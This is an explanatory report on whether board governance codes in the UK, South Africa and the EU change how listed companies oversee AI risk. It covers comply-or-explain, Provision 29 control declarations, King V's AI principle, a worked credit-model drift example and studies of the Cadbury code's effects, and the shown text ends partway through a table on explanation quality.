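# Do board governance codes change how companies manage AI risk?

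## What is a board governance code, and how is it meant to work?

A board governance code is a set of recommended practices for company boards, the groups of directors who are accountable for how their companies behave. It covers matters such as how many directors should come from outside the company, which committees they should form and how they should oversee risk. In most countries that have a code, companies are not legally required to follow it, but they must report on whether they do. They usually report under a rule called "comply or explain", which requires them to follow each provision or state publicly why they have not.

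Governments and investors now expect boards to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence, both at companies that use AI in their own business (deployers) and at the AI laboratories that develop the most capable models. The first modern governance code dates from 1992, and researchers have long asked whether codes change what companies do or mainly what they write. Whether codes can make boards good at handling AI risk depends partly on the answer.

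### What a board does, and why outsiders want rules for it

The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) defines corporate governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled", which is now the standard definition. In this system, the board sets the company's strategic aims, provides leadership, supervises the managers and reports to the shareholders. The shareholders elect the directors and appoint the auditors, who check the directors' financial statements. The shareholders do not manage the company themselves.

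Some directors also work for the company. The JSE, South Africa's main stock exchange, classes directors as executive if they take part in the company's day-to-day management or hold a full-time salaried post there. The other directors are non-executive. An independent director is a non-executive with no tie to the company that could bias their judgement.

In the UK the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator, maintains the code and with it the usual test of independence. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) lists the ties that count against a director:

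- employment by the company in the past five years
- a material business relationship with it in the past three
- pay beyond the director's fee, such as share options
- close family ties with its advisers, directors or senior staff
- significant links with other directors through other companies
- acting for a large shareholder
- more than nine years on the board

The board decides whether a director with any of these ties still counts as independent, and has to explain its view. At least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent on this test.

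Outsiders want rules because managers' interests can conflict with the company's. The Cadbury Committee's examples were takeovers, boardroom succession and directors' pay. Non-executives are there to review the executives' performance and to take the lead when such conflicts arise. The committee conceded that non-executives lack the executives' inside knowledge, so much depends on the information they receive and what they do with it. This disadvantage is presumably larger on a subject as technical as AI.

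### The Cadbury Committee and the case for a code

The FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up the committee in May 1991, under the businessman Sir Adrian Cadbury. Two companies, the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck, had collapsed even though their published accounts looked healthy, according to *Access the report*, Cambridge Judge Business School's short history of the committee. While the committee sat, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International also collapsed, exposing widespread criminal practices, and investigators discovered after the publisher Robert Maxwell's death that he had taken £440m from his companies' pension funds.

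The committee proposed a Code of Best Practice of nineteen short items at a time when many people feared legislation. Under the code, among other things, a board should meet regularly, no one person should have unchecked power to make decisions, at least three non-executives should form an audit committee, and the directors should report on whether the company's internal controls work. The stock exchange would require each listed company to state whether it complied and to give reasons where it did not. The draft of May 1992 drew hostility, and the director general of the Institute of Directors called it "divisive". The final version, published that December, softened several proposals but kept the reporting rule.

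The committee opposed a statute because it thought a law would impose a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to meet its letter than its spirit. A voluntary code could describe best practice, and disclosure would let shareholders press companies to follow it. A smaller company that could not yet meet a provision could explain why. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code.

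Twenty years later Baroness Sarah Hogg, then the FRC's chairman, wrote in her foreword to the FRC's anniversary essays, *Comply or Explain* (2012), that the code had often changed practice faster than law could have. British companies had audit committees long before an EU directive required them, and held those committees to a higher standard of independence.

Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance in Brussels, was more critical in the same volume. He argued that having to explain a departure embarrasses companies, which pushes them all towards the same arrangements whether or not these fit. He proposed dropping "comply" and keeping "explain". The FRC has since raised a similar concern. Its *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) describes how some stakeholders have turned a flexible framework into a compliance exercise from which companies feel they cannot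 depart. The regulator thinks a good explanation is evidence of better governance than ticking boxes. The Cadbury Committee had predicted a similar problem with a statute.

The model still spread quickly. Becht counted versions of it in every EU member state and in more than 60 other countries, with the United States the notable exception. South Africa formed its own committee in 1992 and published its first King Code in 1994, according to *Corporate governance*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The model suited some countries poorly. Family owners in continental Europe were reluctant to give up seats to independent directors, and in the largest German companies employees appoint half of the supervisory board, the separate body that oversees the managers.

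### The legal hook in the UK, South Africa and the EU

A code needs a separate rule to oblige companies to respond to it. In the UK, that rule comes from a second regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which controls the stock market listing rules. The FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires a listed company to include two statements in its annual report. The first explains how the company has applied the code's principles, the broad aims that every company must apply, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate it. The second says whether the company complied throughout the year with all the code's provisions, which are specific practices, and if not, which ones it missed, for how long and why. A company can depart from a provision without breaking the rules if it discloses this in the statement.

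South Africa combines disclosure with mandatory rules. The JSE requires companies on its main board to adopt and apply the King Code. Under this "apply and explain" approach, a company is assumed to apply every principle and must explain how. The exchange has also made some King practices mandatory by copying them into its own requirements. For example, the chair and the chief executive must be different people, and the board must have an audit committee, a remuneration committee and a social and ethics committee, each with at least three members. The lawyer Yaniv Kleitman (2026) writes in *King V* that, under the latest edition of the code, companies must disclose their compliance with all of it, but only certain parts bind them.

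A recommended practice can become a stock exchange rule and then a legal requirement. In 2017 the Johannesburg Stock Exchange (JSE) began requiring companies to hold a yearly advisory shareholder vote on directors' pay, to support a recommendation in South Africa's King Code of the time. In May 2026 South African company law began to require shareholder approval of pay policies, and the JSE (2026) proposed dropping its own rule for most companies because it duplicated the law.

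EU law sets what companies must report about their governance and leaves the governance standards to national codes. Article 20 of *Directive 2013/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires a corporate governance statement in or alongside the management report. The company must name the code it follows and explain any departures from it, or explain why it follows none of the code's provisions. It must also describe the main features of its internal control and risk management, but only as they relate to financial reporting. Since 2002, German law has required the boards of listed companies to declare every year that they have complied and will comply with the German code's recommendations, or to list the exceptions. The UK still has its own version of the EU duty in the FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements*. A company satisfies the comply-or-explain part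 of that duty by making the two statements set out in the listing rules.

### Which companies the rules reach

All three mechanisms depend on a stock market listing, so none applies to private companies. Their details differ in ways that matter for large technology firms.

Companies listed in the commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds categories must report against the UK code, even if they are incorporated abroad. The code does not cover companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller, growing firms. Many of them use a lighter code from the Quoted Companies Alliance. Focusrite's *QCA Code Review FY24* (2024), for instance, is a matrix for checking the company against that code's ten principles.

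The full King Code applies to companies on the JSE's main board. Companies on ALTX, the exchange's smaller market, must apply only the part on governing structures and delegation. A company whose main listing is on another approved exchange need not comply with the JSE's governance rules if it confirms that it meets those of its home exchange. Under the same directive, the EU duty binds companies that are governed by the law of a member state and have securities on a regulated market, so it does not cover an American company whose shares also trade in Frankfurt.

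These rules cover most large European and South African banks, insurers and retailers that deploy AI systems, but they do not require an AI laboratory that is privately held, or listed only in New York, to report against a governance code.

### From code to conduct

Comply or explain is meant to work in five steps. The code sets a norm, each board adopts it or departs from it, the company reports what the board did, shareholders read and assess the report, and their pressure changes what the company does. Each step depends on certain conditions.

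A norm is useful only if someone can tell whether a company meets it. Anyone can check whether half the directors are independent by the code's criteria. The UK principle that a board should maintain an "effective risk management and internal control framework" is far harder to check, because almost any arrangement can seem effective until it fails. AI risks fall under hard-to-check norms like this one unless a code sets more specific ones. A norm also has to suit the companies it covers, and Becht doubted that one best practice could suit very different companies and markets.

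A board is supposed to decide whether to follow a provision based on the company's own circumstances. This requires directors who know how their company works in practice and feel free to depart from a provision that does not fit. If they adopt a provision only to avoid explaining a departure, the company gets a committee or policy that nobody there wanted and that may do little.

Companies' reporting has to be accurate and specific. The FRC asks companies to explain any departure from the code clearly, giving the background, a convincing case for the alternative, its risks and how they will reduce them, and when they intend to comply. Many explanations do not meet this standard. The FRC quotes companies that kept a non-independent chair and offered little more than an assurance that the chair was leading the board effectively. Wording this general could appear in any company's report and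 gives readers nothing to assess. The FRC also found several companies that declared full compliance but had departed from one or more provisions without disclosing it. Auditors provide only a limited check. In the UK, they review the compliance statement only where it concerns certain provisions, mainly those on audit, risk and internal control. Under the EU directive, they check that the company has explained its departures but give no opinion on the quality of the explanations.

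The Cadbury Committee wanted the compliance statement to give shareholders a "ready-made agenda" for their dealings with boards. It counted mainly on pension funds, insurers and other institutions, which by then owned most quoted shares in Britain. These investors have to read the statements, understand the company well enough to judge its reasons for departing from the code, and avoid treating every departure as a fault. The format does not make this easier. Becht noted that a large company with unusual arrangements might publish more than a hundred pages of explanation, while one that complied with everything, or with nothing, could say so in one sentence.

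Investors' judgement puts pressure on a company only if they are willing to argue or vote, and the committee saw that they might simply sell their shares. The UK code gives them a regular vote, since every director should stand for re-election each year. When a fifth or more of the votes go against the board's recommendation, the company should say how it will find out why. Gerhard Cromme, who chaired the commission behind the German code, believed that capital markets would punish companies that ignored it. *Shareholder Wealth vs. Stakeholder interests*, by the legal scholar Brigitte Haar, finds mixed evidence for this. A study of large British companies suggested that investors tolerate non-compliance when financial results are good enough. German board chairmen surveyed in 2012 ranked shareholders only third as a source of pressure, behind the media and the advisers who tell investors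 how to vote.

A board can respond even to strong shareholder pressure by rewriting its report without changing how the company manages risk. Shareholders also press hardest about losses they expect to bear themselves, so they have much less reason to press the board when an AI system harms job applicants or the general public and the company bears little of the cost.

### Three things a code might change

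A governance code can change a company's board structure, its disclosure or its actual handling of risk, and evidence of one kind of change does not establish the others. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and a code tells its board to oversee the risk. The bank might change its board structure by appointing a director who understands machine learning and setting up a technology committee. It might change its disclosure by adding a page to its annual report on how the board oversees AI. It might change how it handles risk if staff start testing the system for errors, report the results upwards and withdraw it when it fails. These changes can happen together, as the theory of codes assumes, but the committee could meet twice a year and alter nothing, the page could describe a policy that nobody uses, and a bank with excellent testing could publish nothing about it.

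The Cadbury Committee wrote that structures and rules matter because they provide a framework, "but what counts is the way in which they are put to use". Still, the clearest successes codes can show are in structure. Hogg pointed out that British companies still commonly combined the roles of chairman and chief executive in 1992, and that this was highly unusual by 2012. Some of the later rise in compliance might have happened without the code, however. The committee wrote that its code closely reflected existing best practice, and around two-thirds of the 250 largest UK listed companies already had audit committees when it reported.

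Most research concerns structure and disclosure, because annual reports are public and researchers can count what is in them. The simplest studies count formal compliance, meaning what companies declare. Better ones measure actual compliance by checking those declarations against what outsiders can see the companies doing. Others read the text and separate boilerplate from substantive disclosure, which names concrete controls, systems or targets. Some researchers compare compliance with profits or share prices, but Haar warns that such correlations are hard to interpret, because governance may improve results or successful companies may find it easier to comply. A good share price is also weak evidence that a company handles a particular risk well.

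Companies leave less public evidence of how they handle risk. *Study on the effectiveness of the framework for corporate governance* (Thomadakis, Sproge and colleagues, 2025) examined the rules in ten EU member states for the European Commission. Most of these states do not require listed companies to assess their internal control systems regularly and publish whether they work. Researchers asking whether a code had improved those controls would therefore often have no published assessment to start from.

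## What do the codes now ask boards to do about AI?

The UK and South Africa have changed their codes in ways relevant to AI, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. The UK added a general declaration about internal controls, which covers AI only if the board decides it should. South Africa's new code, King V, refers to AI explicitly and sets out what boards should disclose about it. Codes in EU countries mostly rely on general provisions about risk.

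### The UK: a declaration about controls

An internal control is a procedure that keeps a risk within limits, such as a rule that a second person must approve every large payment. Provision 29 of the UK code concerns material controls, whose failure could seriously harm the company or mislead its investors. The board should monitor the company's risk management and internal control framework and review its effectiveness at least once a year. This work should cover all material controls, whether they concern finance, operations, reporting or legal compliance. The annual report should then contain:

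- a description of how the board monitored and reviewed the framework
- a declaration of the effectiveness of the material controls on the balance sheet date, the last day of the financial year
- a description of any material control that was not working effectively on that date, what the company has done or plans to do about it, and how it has dealt with problems it reported earlier

Many companies already reported on their controls. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* reports that, of 100 companies sampled in its 2023 review, 84 said they had reviewed their controls and 69 reported on effectiveness, but only 27 covered all their material controls. The declaration is new, and it covers more than the financial controls that American law requires companies to report on.

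The first declarations are due in 2027, and the audit firm EY expects them from mid-February, when companies with a December year-end start to publish their annual reports. A company whose financial year starts in October will first make a declaration for the year to September 2027. The provision on declarations is "comply or explain", like the code's other provisions, so a board that cannot tell whether a control is effective may say so and explain why.

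The UK code does not mention AI. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), which the regulator last updated in December 2026, mentions it in two places. One is a suggested question for directors about whether they know which emerging technologies the company uses, for example in its reporting. The other is a list of risks that material controls could cover, which includes AI as a technology risk alongside cybersecurity and data protection. The guidance is not mandatory, and it leaves each board to decide which controls are material by considering how a failure could affect the company, its shareholders and other stakeholders.

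In its *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, a set of answers to companies' questions, the FRC declines to give an opinion on whether a company has chosen the right controls or enough of them. It believes most companies have identified between 30 and 50 controls, and some financial firms more.

With so few controls for a whole company, some are very broad. The telecoms company BT sorts its risks into 13 categories and counts its entire framework for managing each category as one material control, according to EY's *Provision 29* (2026), a review of more than 100 annual reports from large listed companies. A declaration that such a framework is effective gives readers little information about any single AI system within it.

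Companies' reports will also give little detail about their controls. The FRC does not expect companies to list their material controls or describe how they tested them, and it does not require an independent check. It expects most reports under the provision to be no longer than two pages. A few companies already give more detail. The water company United Utilities, for example, lists its key controls beside the risks they address. EY expects this to remain rare, because companies have to describe only the controls that have failed. Even then, it thinks many will name only the area of risk, not the control.

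The provision may still change what companies do before anyone publishes a declaration. EY reports that many companies outside financial services have been building up the specialist teams that check the work of operating staff, such as compliance and cybersecurity. In the annual reports it reviewed, 41% of companies mentioned testing their material controls. EY sells advice on these preparations, so it has an interest in presenting them as substantial, but it describes changes to staffing and testing as well as to wording.

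### South Africa: AI by name

The Institute of Directors in South Africa (IoDSA) and the King Committee published King V on 31 October 2025. It replaces King IV and cuts the number of principles from 17 to 13, according to Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025). South Africa has no dedicated AI law, so King V's Principle 10 is the main governance standard on AI for listed companies, according to the law firm ENS's *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026).

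Under Principle 10 of the IoDSA's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), the board should govern data, information and technology in a way that helps the organisation sustain and optimise its strategy and objectives. Under the supporting practices, the board should set the direction for technology, approve policies, oversee how managers carry them out, and consider obtaining periodic assurance that the arrangements are effective, lawful and ethical. It may delegate this work to a committee, such as the one responsible for risk.

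The practices also cover technology that a company buys from others. Companies should set minimum requirements for the assurance that a supplier provides about its controls over significant risks. This matters for AI because a company often cannot see directly how its supplier built or tested a model.

Under King V, the board should see that the company assesses the risks of emerging technologies in general and keeps them within its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. King V adds two expectations specific to AI. The first is that the company's use of AI should adhere to nine values: ethics, human centricity, accountability, transparency, explainability, security, privacy, fairness and trustworthiness. The practice includes no test for any of them. To judge whether a credit model is fair, a board has to choose its own definition of fairness, and definitions can conflict.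 For example, refusing the same share of applicants from two groups may mean refusing more applicants who would have repaid in one group than in the other.

The other expectation is that there is clear accountability for what AI systems decide and do, and that people can oversee and override them. It is easier to check because an outsider with access to the company could find out who is accountable for a system and whether staff can overturn its decisions. The strength of these arrangements should match the risk to the organisation and its stakeholders, so a board should also consider harm to people such as loan applicants, even if the company itself would lose little.

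King V comes with a reporting template, the IoDSA's *King V Disclosure Framework 2025* (2025), which any organisation that claims to apply the code must use. The board must approve the disclosures, and the organisation should review them at least once a year and publish them on its website. For each principle, the organisation declares that it has implemented all the recommended practices except those it lists. It must explain why it left those out and what it did instead to achieve the principle.

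Under Principle 10, the company also reports whether the board is satisfied that, among other things, the company's use of technology is effective, compliant and ethical, and that it manages the risks of emerging technologies effectively. On AI, it reports whether the board is satisfied that accountability is clear and that automated systems are subject to human oversight and override in proportion to their risk.

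The template is a response to poor reporting. Parmi Natesan, the IoDSA's chief executive, told IT-Online that reporting under King IV often came across as "boiler plate and too general", because companies could choose the format and some of the content. The list of exceptions should help, since a company that leaves out a practice must now identify it by number. The AI disclosure seems less likely to solve the problem, because every company could publish the same sentence by repeating the template's own words after "the board is satisfied that". The IoDSA tells boards that the template is no substitute for judgement and that they should provide all material information. Most companies will publish their first reports under King V in 2027, and Natesan says in JSE Magazine's *Critical point* that it is too early to judge its impact.

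### EU countries: general wording about risk

The EU's reporting duty covers only controls over financial reporting. Several national codes go further, but they address AI mainly through general provisions on risk and technology.

The Dutch code, which is among the more specific, tasks the audit committee with overseeing how managers use information and communication technology, including the risks of cyberattacks. A revision of March 2025, which applies to financial years from 2025, added a fuller statement on risk management. Managers should state how much certainty their systems provide that the company is managing its operational and compliance risks effectively, and should give sufficient insight into any failings in those systems. The UK declaration is about whether particular controls were effective on one date. Because the Dutch statement is about degrees of certainty, a Dutch company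 could admit to limited confidence in its systems without declaring that a control had failed.

The German code of 2022 recommends that companies describe the main features of their entire internal control and risk management system and comment on whether it is adequate and effective. The Italian code of 2020 recommends that the board assess at least once a year whether the company's internal control and risk management system is adequate and effective. The Belgian code of 2020 makes the board responsible for approving the framework for internal control and risk management and reviewing how managers put it into practice. Denmark's recommendations of 2020 ask boards to consider the company's most important risks and to report on them and on how the company manages them.

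None of these four codes contains a recommendation specifically about AI. They apply to AI risk only to the extent that a board considers it important. Denmark's accounting law applies the comply-or-explain method to the related but narrower subject of data ethics, requiring large companies to report on their data ethics policy or explain why they have none.

### A worked example: a credit model that drifts

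Suppose a listed lender uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan. The lender trained the model on loans from years when borrowers with irregular incomes often missed payments. Since then, freelance work has become common among people with steady finances, but the model still treats an irregular income as a warning sign, so it now refuses many applicants who would have repaid. Engineers call this drift, which means that a model's performance worsens as conditions move away from those in its training data.

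This kind of drift is hard to notice because the lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its default rate might even fall, which would look like success. To find the error, staff would have to examine refusals, for example by having experienced loan officers reassess a sample.

If the lender is listed in London, its board first has to decide whether its controls over the model are material. Lost business and possible complaints of unfair treatment are reasons to decide that they are. But the board might consider the losses small compared with those from fraud or a funding crisis and decide the controls are not material, in which case the declaration would not cover the model.

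If the board does include the controls, it should receive reports on them during the year and review whether they work. The FRC does not expect a company to report a control failure that it has fixed by the balance sheet date, unless the problem has become public. Suppose the lender's financial year ends in December, and staff discover the drift in May and retrain the model by October. The lender could refuse sound applicants for months and still declare its controls effective without mentioning the failure.

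If the model is still drifting in December and the board concludes that the control is not working, the annual report should describe the control and the planned remedy, though the lender may leave out confidential information. But if the lender's material control is a broad credit-risk framework, the board might still reasonably declare it effective. In EY's view, faults in the smaller controls beneath a material control do not automatically make it ineffective, provided the company detects them and fixes them promptly.

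If nobody has noticed the drift, the board can declare the controls effective in good faith. Under UK law, according to the FRC's guidance, directors are liable only to the company for errors in these parts of the annual report, and only if they knowingly or recklessly made a false statement or dishonestly concealed a material fact. This protects honest directors who rely on their staff, but it weakens their incentive to search for errors that nobody has reported.

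If the lender is listed in Johannesburg, its board has more specific duties concerning the model. It should see that the company has assessed the model's risks, that someone is accountable for the model's decisions, and that people can oversee and override it. For example, the lender might let loan officers overturn a refusal. Its report would then state that the board is satisfied with the arrangements.

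That statement could be true while the drift continued. A loan officer who reviews applications one at a time may find each refusal plausible, and can correct only the cases someone raises. Finding a pattern across thousands of refusals takes statistical monitoring, which an override power does not provide. King V would require more disclosure if the lender had no override at all. The lender would have to list the practice as an exception, explain why it had not adopted it and describe what it did instead. A UK lender would not have to disclose this gap unless its board treated it as a failure of a material control.

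A lender listed in Amsterdam would state how much certainty its systems provide about operational risks, and a lender listed in Frankfurt would comment on whether its overall control system was adequate and effective. Neither would have to mention the credit model unless the board considered the problem serious enough to affect those statements.

In every one of these countries, a reader of the annual report could still be unable to find out:

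- how many loan decisions the model makes
- how often it refuses people who would have repaid, and whether some groups suffer more than others
- who tested it, when, and against what standard
- whether refused applicants know that a model assessed them, and how they can challenge the result

Companies could disclose their use of AI in more detail than King V's template requires. The law firm CMS suggests that a credible statement on responsible AI would cover which systems an organisation uses, how risky each one is, how it tests them and audits them for bias, when a person can review or override a result, and how the people affected can seek redress.

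### What no code requires

None of these codes sets a testing standard for AI. The FRC's guidance allows boards to use a recognised internal control framework, such as one from the standards body ISO, but does not require it. King V tells boards only to consider periodic assurance over technology, and does not specify what an assessor should test or how often. A lender that checked its model once, before using it, might satisfy a board that asked few questions.

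The codes also set no risk thresholds, such as an error rate above which a company must stop using a system. The UK and South African codes ask boards to decide how much risk the company is willing to take, but boards choose the level themselves and need not publish it as a number. When a company reports that its AI risk is "within appetite", readers therefore cannot tell how much risk it accepts.

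None of the codes requires companies to report AI incidents publicly. The FRC's guidance recommends reporting significant control failures to the board, even after staff have fixed them, along with recurring near misses, but these reports are internal. King V's template includes a statement on whether the company has responded appropriately to significant cyberattacks and privacy breaches, but has no equivalent for cases where an AI system has harmed people or made serious errors.

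The drafters had reasons for leaving out such requirements. A code has to cover banks, mines and retailers, and an error rate acceptable for product recommendations could be disastrous in medical diagnosis. The FRC warns that prescribing a single approach could lead boards to underestimate the importance of culture and behaviour, while the IoDSA does not want companies to treat its recommended practices as rules. These are good arguments against putting one numerical limit in a general code, but weaker ones against requiring companies to publish the limits they have chosen and whether they have kept to them, since companies could still set limits that suit their business.

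## Did the UK code change boards, or only their annual reports?

The code did change boards. After 1992 British companies added non-executive directors in large numbers, and the boards that gained them became more willing to remove a chief executive whose results were poor. The requirement to explain departures from the code, under "comply or explain", has worked much less well, because companies have mostly given weak reasons or none. It is harder to tell whether the code also improved how companies control particular risks, since researchers have seldom found a way to measure this.

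### Chief executives after Cadbury

Removing a failing chief executive is one of the few board decisions that outsiders can observe and date. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos therefore used it in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (2002) to test whether the code had made boards better supervisors. They drew a random sample of industrial companies listed in London at the end of 1988 and followed the 460 with enough data until 1996. They replaced any company that left the exchange with a newly listed one of similar size and the same compliance status.

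The study looked at two Cadbury recommendations: that a board should have at least three non-executives, and that different people should be chair and chief executive. Of the 460 companies, 150 met both throughout the period, 22 never did, and 288 started to during it, most of them after 1992. Among those 288, the average share of non-executives on the board rose from 26% to 47%, mainly because the companies added seats. Before adopting the recommendations, 39% of them had one person in both jobs, and afterwards none did.

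The researchers used news reports to judge whether a company had forced its chief executive out. They counted a departure as forced if the press reported a dismissal. They also counted it if the press reported a resignation or poor company results, provided the executive was under 60 and had not left for another job or because of ill health.

The adopters forced out 2.71% of their chief executives a year in the four years before adoption (30 cases) and 4.98% a year in the four years after (58 cases). At the companies that had met both recommendations all along, the rate fell from 3.76% to 3.14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

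The extra dismissals came at companies with poor results. Among adopters in the least profitable quarter of the sample, the yearly rate of forced departures rose from 5.5% to 10.8%. In the most profitable quarter, no company forced out its chief executive in either period. Long-standing compliers in the least profitable quarter had a rate of 10.0% in both periods, close to the adopters' new rate.

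This pattern held, narrowly, when the researchers allowed for company size and share ownership. Depending on the measure, a result at least this strong would turn up between 2% and 7% of the time if adoption made no difference. The increase seems to have come from the larger share of non-executives. Separating the two top jobs had no detectable effect on dismissals.

A recession or a general change of mood among investors is unlikely to explain the result, because either would also have affected the companies that had long complied with the code. The comparison does not rule out causes specific to the adopters, which chose when to comply. Shareholders angry about poor results might have demanded new directors and a new chief executive at the same time, in which case the code would explain less of the change. The measure is also biased towards finding a link with performance, because the researchers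 relied partly on press reports of poor results to decide which departures were forced. But the pattern was similar when they counted every departure, forced or not.

More dismissals need not mean better-run companies either. The researchers made this point themselves, as Purdue News reported.

### Non-executives and profits

Two of the three researchers, Dahya and McConnell, then looked at profits in *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation* (2007). They studied 1,124 industrial companies over the same years, focusing on the recommendation to have at least three non-executives. Of the companies, 509 adopted it, 336 had always met it and 279 never did.

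The main measure was return on assets, defined as profit before interest, tax and depreciation as a percentage of the company's assets. The adopters' average return rose from 7.76% in the year before adoption to 9.71% two years after it. Companies in the same industries that had always complied rose from 9.52% to 9.64%. The gain was worth about £4.3m a year before tax to the average adopter, and most of it came from tighter control of overheads.

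Profits at the adopters had been falling before they appointed the new directors, and companies often recover from a bad spell whatever their boards do. Dahya and McConnell therefore matched each adopter with companies in its industry that were about as profitable in the year before adoption. Over the same three years, the matched companies that had always complied improved by 0.44 percentage points and those that never complied by 0.05, so the adopters improved by 1.5 to 1.9 points more. A year later, in a smaller sample, the difference was about one point.

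Share prices also rose when companies announced the appointments that brought them up to three non-executives. The average rise was 0.44% over two days, after allowing for market movements, compared with 0.17% for announcements of new executive directors.

Dahya and McConnell argue that the Cadbury report put outside pressure on companies, so the timing of the appointments depended less than usual on each company's own circumstances. The dates support this, since a quarter of the adopters in the sample had three non-executives at the end of 1992 and more than half did a year later. But a board that responded promptly may also have been overhauling the company in other ways, and matching on past profits cannot rule that out. The researchers declined to endorse a compulsory minimum and warned that their result might be specific to Britain or to those years.

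They found no effect on profits or share prices from separating the chair and chief executive. *The Cadbury Code Reforms and Corporate Performance* (2009) likewise reports better performance at companies that adopted the code, but no gain from splitting the two jobs. Baroness Hogg chose the near-disappearance of the combined role to illustrate the code's influence, but these researchers could not connect it to better results. The split could still be worthwhile if it prevents an occasional disaster like Maxwell's, which would hardly show in averages across ordinary companies.

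### Complying without explaining

These studies record only whether companies complied, and ignore their explanations for not complying. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined both. They read the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from December 1998 to June 2004. The Combined Code, which succeeded the Cadbury code, was in force throughout.

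The researchers tracked eight provisions on matters such as board composition, committees and the length of directors' contracts. They left out the provision on internal control because they lacked the information to judge compliance. A provision on overseeing AI would present the same difficulty.

Average compliance with each provision rose from 76.7% in 1998 to 91.4% in 2004, and the share of companies missing at least one provision fell from over 90% to 44%. The biggest increases were in two provisions that went beyond the Cadbury code. Compliance with the limit of about a year on executives' contracts rose from 35% to 80%. Compliance with the provision on naming a senior independent director, to whom shareholders can take concerns, rose from 57% to 92%. These provisions had the most room to rise, but the fact that practice changed most where the provisions were new is also some reason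 to credit the code.

The explanations were much poorer. Companies gave none for 17% of departures, although the rules required one. Arcot and colleagues sorted the rest into "specific" explanations, which contained something checkable about the company's own circumstances, and "general" explanations, which did not. BBA gave a specific explanation for having no senior independent director in 1998, saying that three non-executives had joined within the past year and the board wanted time to settle before choosing. Reuters gave a general one in 1999, saying that it considered such an appointment unnecessary at present.

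The researchers roughly estimated that companies complied in about 90 of every 100 cases. In the other ten, companies gave no explanation in two, an unconvincing one in six and a real one in two. The grading was generous, since a reason could count as specific without making business sense. For example, GlaxoSmithKline justified two-year notice periods for executives partly by the need to protect its intellectual property, and the researchers did not ask whether shorter contracts would have protected it just as well.

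Specific explanations became more common after 2001, but individual companies did not learn to write better ones. Most repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance, and those with poor explanations switched sooner. Only one company in the sample stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific, checkable reason that was not temporary. If companies were adjusting their governance to changing circumstances, as the theory of comply or explain assumes, there should have been many more such cases.

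The researchers also asked whether investors could have profited from reading the explanations. They compared two hypothetical portfolios, one of companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons for departing from the code, and one of companies that departed with a general reason or none. The first portfolio returned 5% a year more. After an adjustment for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, both of which are associated with share returns, the gap exceeded 12% a year. Compliance alone made no significant difference, and companies that departed with specific reasons did about as well as those that complied.

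Arcot and colleagues read this as a sign that poor explanations can reveal poor governance, and that investors had not noticed. They admit in a footnote that they did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and that it probably differed between the groups. Some of the 12% may therefore have had nothing to do with governance. The sample also leaves out companies that had collapsed or shrunk by the end of 2003, because it was built by tracing back the companies in the index at that date. The result is suggestive, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of the gap.

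The supermarket chain Morrison is their main example of how shareholders behave. It had no non-executive directors, departed from six of the eight provisions and explained its departures poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while its results were good. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and that July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, soon followed by three more. By July 2005 its shares had lagged the index of the hundred largest companies by nearly 40%. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. The chief executive resigned, and Sir Ken Morrison gave up his operational duties.

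Because of the code, every investor could see years before the trouble began that Morrison's board was unusual. They acted on this only after they had lost money, and then they demanded compliance rather than a better explanation.

### When flexibility is worth having

Arcot and colleagues then proposed a way to decide which provisions should stay voluntary. Flexibility is useful when a company has a good reason to depart from a provision and harmful when it doesn't. For each provision, they divided the number of departures with a specific explanation by the number with none. If the ratio is below one, unexplained departures outnumber those with a specific explanation, and a legal requirement might work better.

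The ratio was below one for three provisions: that at least a third of the board should be non-executive, that most non-executives should be independent, and that only independent directors should sit on the remuneration committee. The researchers thought little would be lost by making the two provisions on board composition compulsory, since 98% and 95% of companies already met them. The ratio was much higher for the provisions on appointing a senior independent director and on the make-up of the audit committee, where companies had more varied and more convincing reasons for not complying.

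The measure is crude because a company may have a sound reason for departing from the code and not write it down, or may write down a specific reason that is a bad one. A law could also include standard exemptions, such as a grace period after a director resigns, which would remove some of the advantage of a voluntary code.

The test can work only where a departure is visible, as it would be with King V's practice on overriding AI systems. It would not work for a general duty to manage technology risk, since hardly any company would report that it was failing to manage its risks.

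### Seven marks of a good explanation

Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, graded companies' explanations in more detail. They covered FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5, the first year of a much stricter version of the code, and in 2011/12. Between those years, the share of companies departing from at least one provision fell from 75% to 47%, and the number of departures fell from 537 to 253.

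They judged the explanations on seven marks of quality:

| Mark | What they looked for | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Explanation at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Provision named by number, with a tailored explanation beside it | under 40% | about 60% |
| Originality | No copying from other companies | little sign of copying, in a test on one provision | (same test) |
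| Length | Enough words to describe the circumstances | 74 on average | 87 on average |
| Complexity | Readable prose | nearly all difficult to read | nearly all difficult to read |
| Specificity | Reasons particular to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors raising concerns | none | none |

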